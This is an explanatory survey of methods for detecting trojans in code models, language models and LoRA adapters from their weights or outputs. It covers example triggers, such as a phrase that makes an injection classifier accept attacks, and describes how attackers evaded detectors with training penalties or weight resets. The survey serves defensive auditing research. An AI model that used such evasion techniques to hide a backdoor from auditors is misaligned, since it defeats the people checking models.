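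These clusters suggest that fully fine-tuned models detect the trigger before the final layer. When a vulnerable function with the trigger reaches that layer, its features already differ from those of an ordinary vulnerable function, so the layer may need little change to label it "safe".

An auditor could not use the clusters directly, because seeing them requires functions that contain the trigger. But the clusters do prove that the weights differ in a way that matters, since the clean and trojaned models process the same triggered functions differently. The density plots could easily have missed this difference, because they show how many weights have each value but not where those weights are in the network. Shuffling all the weights in a layer, for example, would ruin the model without changing its curve.

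## What other weight-only detectors show about auditing

The Houston researchers looked for one pattern in one layer. Other weight-only detectors compare whole models or take each weight's position into account, and some separate trojaned from clean models almost perfectly. Their success depends largely on what the auditor has besides the suspect model. The auditor may have nothing else, the clean model that the attacker started from, or a large collection of reference models, each known to be clean or trojaned.

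### A model with nothing to compare it to

An auditor who has only a suspect model's weights has to look for something unusual within them. Fields and colleagues compare the rows of the final layer with each other, which reveals little when there are only two rows. An auditor could compare layers or attention heads instead, but these differ widely in clean models too, so an auditor who had not seen clean models would not know which differences indicate a trojan.

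Some later rounds of the TrojAI programme came close to this situation by giving competitors only one clean and one trojaned model as training examples. Reese and colleagues describe detection with so little data as theoretically very challenging. One of the most successful methods trained several "student" models to imitate the suspect model and looked for differences between them and the original. The students replace the missing reference models, but training them requires running the suspect model, so this is not a weight-only audit.

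In theory, no weight-only audit can rule out every possible trojan. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, reviews proofs that an attacker who constructs a network's weights directly can hide a trojan from anyone who inspects them. For one class of deep networks, this holds even if the auditor has unlimited computing power. The proofs do not cover attackers who install a trojan by training on poisoned data, as the Houston researchers did. Khilar cites an argument that if a model can learn a trojan from examples, an auditor can also reconstruct it from the weights, so ordinary data poisoning may still be detectable.

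### A model and its clean base

Most code models start from a public pretrained model, so an auditor can often download the clean base and subtract its weights from those of the suspect model. Reese and colleagues write that this makes detection significantly easier, because only the changes from fine-tuning remain.

However, most of those changes come from learning the ordinary task. When Hussain and colleagues subtracted the pretrained attention weights from those of fine-tuned CodeBERT and CodeT5 models, they found no consistent difference between clean and trojaned models. They compared the overall size of the changes, with one clean model per architecture, while Khilar used several clean models and looked for changes linked to particular words.

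In Khilar's experiments, small language models learned to answer questions such as "What is the capital of Peru?" The trojan made them agree with a wrong answer suggested by the user whenever the prompt began with a phrase such as "Quartz ledger:". Khilar's method measures how strongly the weight changes in the early layers act on each token in the vocabulary. These raw scores are almost useless, because they depend mainly on the base model. Even two unrelated clean fine-tunes rank the tokens similarly, with a correlation of 0.78. The method therefore compares each score with the same token's scores in about five clean fine-tunes of the same base:

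standard score = (score in suspect − average score in clean models) ÷ standard deviation in clean models

For example, a token that scores 20 in the suspect model is unremarkable if it averages 19 in the clean models with a standard deviation of 2, since its standard score is only 0.5. A token that scores 9 is far more suspicious if it averages 5 with a standard deviation of 0.5, because its standard score is 8.

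For ordinary trojans in SmolLM2-360M and GPT-2-medium, the top-ranked token was part of the real trigger in all 14 cases. The method never runs the suspect model, and the clean models do not have to share that model's task.

Khilar did not test code models. The method might find a variable name such as `panel_id` because it is distinctive, but the Houston attack drew its names from a list, which could spread the evidence over several tokens. Dead code would probably be harder to find, because it consists mostly of common tokens, and the method works worst on those.

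An attacker who knows the method can also defeat it. When Khilar added a training penalty that kept the trigger's score low, the method failed on every model, while the trojan still worked every time and accuracy on ordinary questions did not change. In another experiment, Khilar reset all the weights that the method examines to their clean values, and the attack still succeeded 97% of the time. The method detects a side effect of learning the trigger, which helps explain why an attacker can evade detection without harming the trojan.

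### Learning from labelled models

With enough reference models, an auditor doesn't need to know in advance what a trojan looks like in the weights. A detector can learn the difference from examples. Reese and colleagues describe a simple version called linear weight classification, which has four steps:

1. Subtract the weights of a clean reference model from each model, and rescale each weight matrix so that large values in one do not dominate.
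2. Train a small classifier on each matrix separately, and keep the 25 matrices that best distinguish trojaned from clean models.
3. Test every weight in those matrices on its own, and keep the 1,000 most informative.
4. Combine the 1,000 weights into one score with logistic regression.

The measure of success is the AUC, the chance that a detector scores a random trojaned model above a random clean one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1.0 is perfect. The method's third step keeps the weights whose individual AUCs are furthest from 0.5 in either direction, because a weight that is usually lower in trojaned models is as useful as one that is usually higher.

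The last step calculates

probability of a trojan = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(*w* · *x* + *b*))

where *x* is the list of 1,000 selected weights, and *w* and *b* are numbers learned from the reference models. The formula has the same form as a two-class classifier, but its input is a model instead of a picture or a piece of code.

The method did well in most of the TrojAI rounds on which the team tested it.

| TrojAI round | Training models | AUC | Best other detector |
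|---|---|---|---|
| Object detection (round 10) | 144 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Image recognition (round 11) | 288 | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| Object detection (round 13) | 121 | 0.52 | 0.93 |
| Reinforcement learning (round 14) | 238 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Question answering (round 15) | 120 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Reinforcement learning (round 16) | 222 | 0.89 | 1.00 |

The question-answering result shows that weights can reveal trojans in language models. Subtracting a clean reference model helped there, and without it the AUC was only 0.90.

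The two object-detection rounds had similar numbers of models, yet the AUC fell from 0.96 to 0.52. Another team's detector, which used summary statistics of each layer's weights, reached 0.75 on round 13, so the weights did contain some evidence. A third team, whose own method failed on this round, suggested that the round's varied triggers might leave inconsistent traces.

A further experiment is directly relevant to the density plots of Hussain and colleagues. In networks trained from scratch, the order of the units in a layer is arbitrary, so weights in the same position may serve different functions across networks. Sorting each matrix's weights by size makes the networks comparable but discards the positions. For a digit-recognition network, sorting raised the AUC from 0.54 to 0.87. In the image-recognition round, where models typically started from pretrained networks and their positions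 already matched, sorting lowered the AUC from 1.00 to 0.80 for ResNets and from 0.98 to 0.81 for vision transformers.

A density curve discards the weights' positions in the same way. Code models also start from shared pretrained networks, so the Houston plots probably left out useful information.

The TrojanedCM collection is too small to train such a detector on. The method needs separate reference models for each architecture, because only models of the same architecture have matching lists of weights. TrojanedCM's classifiers include two clean and three fully fine-tuned trojaned models per architecture, while the question-answering round had an average of 40.

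Even a larger collection might not be enough. Reese and colleagues conclude that weight analysis works best on small models with reference sets available and is considerably weaker on large, complex ones. They found that, for a fixed dataset and trigger type, detection became less accurate as models grew. They suggest that a model with far more weights than its task requires can spread a trojan over many small changes. They also warn that part of the decline could come from the detector needing more examples, because larger models give it more features to learn from.

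They found that methods for one domain, such as images, often fail in another, such as language. Many detectors were also very sensitive to how the developer had trained the suspect model, including the learning rate and the number of passes through the data. A company that downloads a defect-detection model from a stranger may not know these training details.

### Detectors for LoRA adapters

Developers who adapt a large language model often share only an adapter, a small file of weight changes, instead of the whole model. The most common type is LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. It keeps each weight matrix *W* of the base model fixed and adds a matrix Δ*W*, which is the product of two much thinner matrices:

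Δ*W* = *BA*

If *W* is a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, it contains about 16.8 million weights. At rank 16, *B* has 16 columns and *A* has 16 rows, so the adapter describes the change with only 131,072 numbers. Adapters suit weight-only audits because they contain only the differences from the base model.

Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, trained a detector for each of three base models with roughly 2 to 3 billion weights each, using 400 clean and 100 trojaned adapters per base model. The triggers were the rare token "cf" and the phrase "Important update:", with 1–5% of the training data poisoned.

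From one layer, the researchers took the changes to four attention matrices and calculated five statistics for each. Most of these use singular values, which measure how strongly a matrix acts in each of several independent directions. The idea is that a simple rule linking a trigger to a response may appear as one unusually strong direction. One statistic is the largest singular value's share of the total:

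E = σ₁ ÷ (σ₁ + σ₂ + … + σᵣ)

An update with singular values of 8, 1 and 1 has an E of 0.8, while one with values of 4, 3 and 3 has an E of 0.4. Logistic regression on the 20 statistics correctly classified all 50 clean and 50 trojaned test adapters for each base model.

A perfect result on 50 clean adapters doesn't rule out a false positive rate of several percent. A detector that wrongly flags 6% of clean adapters would still have about a 5% chance of making no mistakes on 50 of them. The poisoned test adapters also had the same kinds of trigger as the training adapters, but a real attacker may use a different kind.

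In *Z-PEFT*, Pitzalis, Shenaj and colleagues (2026) tested how well adapter detectors handle unfamiliar attacks. They used a collection of 13,300 adapters from *PEFTGuard* (2024), which also introduced a detector that feeds adapter weights directly into a neural network. Z-PEFT instead computes singular-value statistics for every attention head. Its AUC was 0.999 on types of adapter it had seen in training. When the researchers trained on three of the four attacks and tested on the fourth, the average AUC was 0.943 for Z-PEFT and 0.840 for PEFTGuard.

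The method of Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues scored 0.468 in this test. Unfamiliar attacks don't fully explain the low score, because the method also scored 0.45, 0.41 and 0.64 on three attacks when Pitzalis and colleagues trained and tested it on the same attack. They describe a version of the method with five statistics instead of 20, and their collection includes only two of the four attention matrices. The comparison may therefore be unfair to the original method, but it does show that a perfect score on one collection doesn't guarantee a good score on another.

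Z-PEFT also failed in some tests. Its AUC fell to 0.635 on an unfamiliar attack called Alpaca, and to 0.263 on adapters made with AdaLoRA, a LoRA variant that adjusts the rank during training. An AUC of 0.263 is well below the 0.5 expected from chance, which means that clean adapters usually scored as more suspicious than trojaned ones.

Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, studied a security classifier, which resembles a trojaned defect detector more closely. The classifier decides whether a prompt is an injection attack, an attempt to make a language model follow an attacker's instructions. With 25 poisoned examples, about 4% of the training set, the phrase "per RFC 8472 section 3.2" made the classifier accept every attack in the test, while its ordinary accuracy stayed around 95%.

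Lelle's weight detector measures how unevenly the adapter's changes are spread across the model's matrices. It perfectly separated 34 clean and trojaned adapters on a Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights. On the 7-billion-weight version, the AUC was only 0.65, because differences in the random starting point affected the weights more than the poisoning did. That figure is imprecise, since only four of the 23 adapters were clean. The detector's threshold for rank 16 also failed at other ranks, missing every trojaned adapter at rank 8 and flagging every clean one at rank 32.

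Lelle also built a behavioural detector, which adds various phrases to prompts and checks whether any of them changes the classifier's answers unusually often. Its thresholds worked without adjustment on the larger Qwen model and a small Llama model. The detector works best when some of the phrases resemble the trigger. When none did, it caught 83–87% of the trojaned adapters with no false alarms, and for a different trigger one of its two statistics failed completely.

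None of these studies tested trojaned code models. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues mention coding tasks in their abstract, but their breakdown lists coding adapters only among the clean training examples. Pitzalis and colleagues used news articles, film reviews, general questions and toxic instructions.

### A scanner that runs the model

In February 2026, Microsoft announced a scanner that, like a weight-only audit, needs only a model's files, but it has to run the model. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues explain in *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026) that trojaned language models tend to memorise their poisoned training examples. The scanner gives the model the formatting tokens that normally come before a user's message and records how it continues under 510 settings. It then searches the outputs for recurring strings, which might include the trigger.

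Next, the scanner adds each candidate string to ordinary prompts and looks for three signs of a trigger: the model processes the string almost separately from the rest of the prompt, its output becomes more predictable, and that output differs from its usual response. According to Khilar, the scanner detected 36 of 41 trojaned models with no false alarms.

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested a trojan that makes a model write insecure code when the trigger appears. Microsoft acknowledges that such triggers are harder to reconstruct than triggers for a fixed response, because insecure code can take many forms. The scanner is for GPT-like models, which generate text one token at a time, so it does not directly apply to classifiers such as the Houston defect detectors.

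The scanner may also struggle when the trigger is a topic instead of a fixed phrase. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) sampled 512 outputs from a model whose trojan responds to obsessive talk about Harry Potter, and only one output was related to the trojan. The samples came from one sampling setting instead of the scanner's 510, so this tested the underlying idea and not the full scanner.

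When the scanner does find a trigger, the auditor gets a piece of text to test. Most weight detectors provide only a score.

### What a pass or a flag is worth

The Houston researchers saw no shift in the final layer of models whose trojans worked almost every time, so a normal-looking final layer is almost no evidence that a code model is safe. If one in 100 downloaded models is trojaned, about one in 100 of those that pass this check is trojaned too.

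A more accurate test has a different problem. The row-average test missed 2% of image classifiers with polygon triggers and wrongly flagged 3.8% of clean ones. Suppose a company applies a test with these error rates to 1,000 models, of which 10 are trojaned. On average, it flags 9.8 trojaned models and 37.6 of the 990 clean ones. That makes about 47 flagged models, of which only about 10 are really trojaned. In general,

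share of flags that are real = *pd* ÷ (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

where *p* is the share of models with trojans, *d* is the share of those that the test detects, and *f* is the share of clean models that it flags. If only one model in 1,000 is trojaned, the same test produces about 39 false alarms for each real detection. Since Reese and colleagues found no coordinated attack in public repositories, the true rate could be lower still.

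In the first example, the false-alarm rate would have to be about 1% for half of the flags to be real. Showing with 95% confidence that a detector does at least that well would require testing it on about 300 clean models without a false alarm, but Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues had 50 for each base model.

If the error rates measured on image classifiers also apply to the company's models, passing this test would be informative, because on average only about 0.2 of the 953 unflagged models would be trojaned. However, those error rates evidently do not apply to code classifiers.

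A flag is therefore a reason to investigate further. Reese and colleagues suggest screening models with weight analysis, which takes little compute, and then checking the suspicious ones with trigger inversion. In this example, that would mean running trigger inversion on 47 models instead of 1,000. For a defect detector, strong confirmation would be a harmless edit that reliably changes its answer from "vulnerable" to "safe" across many functions. The auditor should try the same edit on a clean model fine-tuned for the same task, because ordinary training can also produce weaknesses that look like trojans.

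Such confirmation may not be possible. *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored*, a benchmark of detection methods for language models, found that some could flag poisoned models but none could reliably reveal the trojan. A company could then be unable to prove whether a suspicious model contains one. For a classifier as small as CodeBERT, the safest response may be to discard it and fine-tune a new one from the official pretrained model on data the company trusts.
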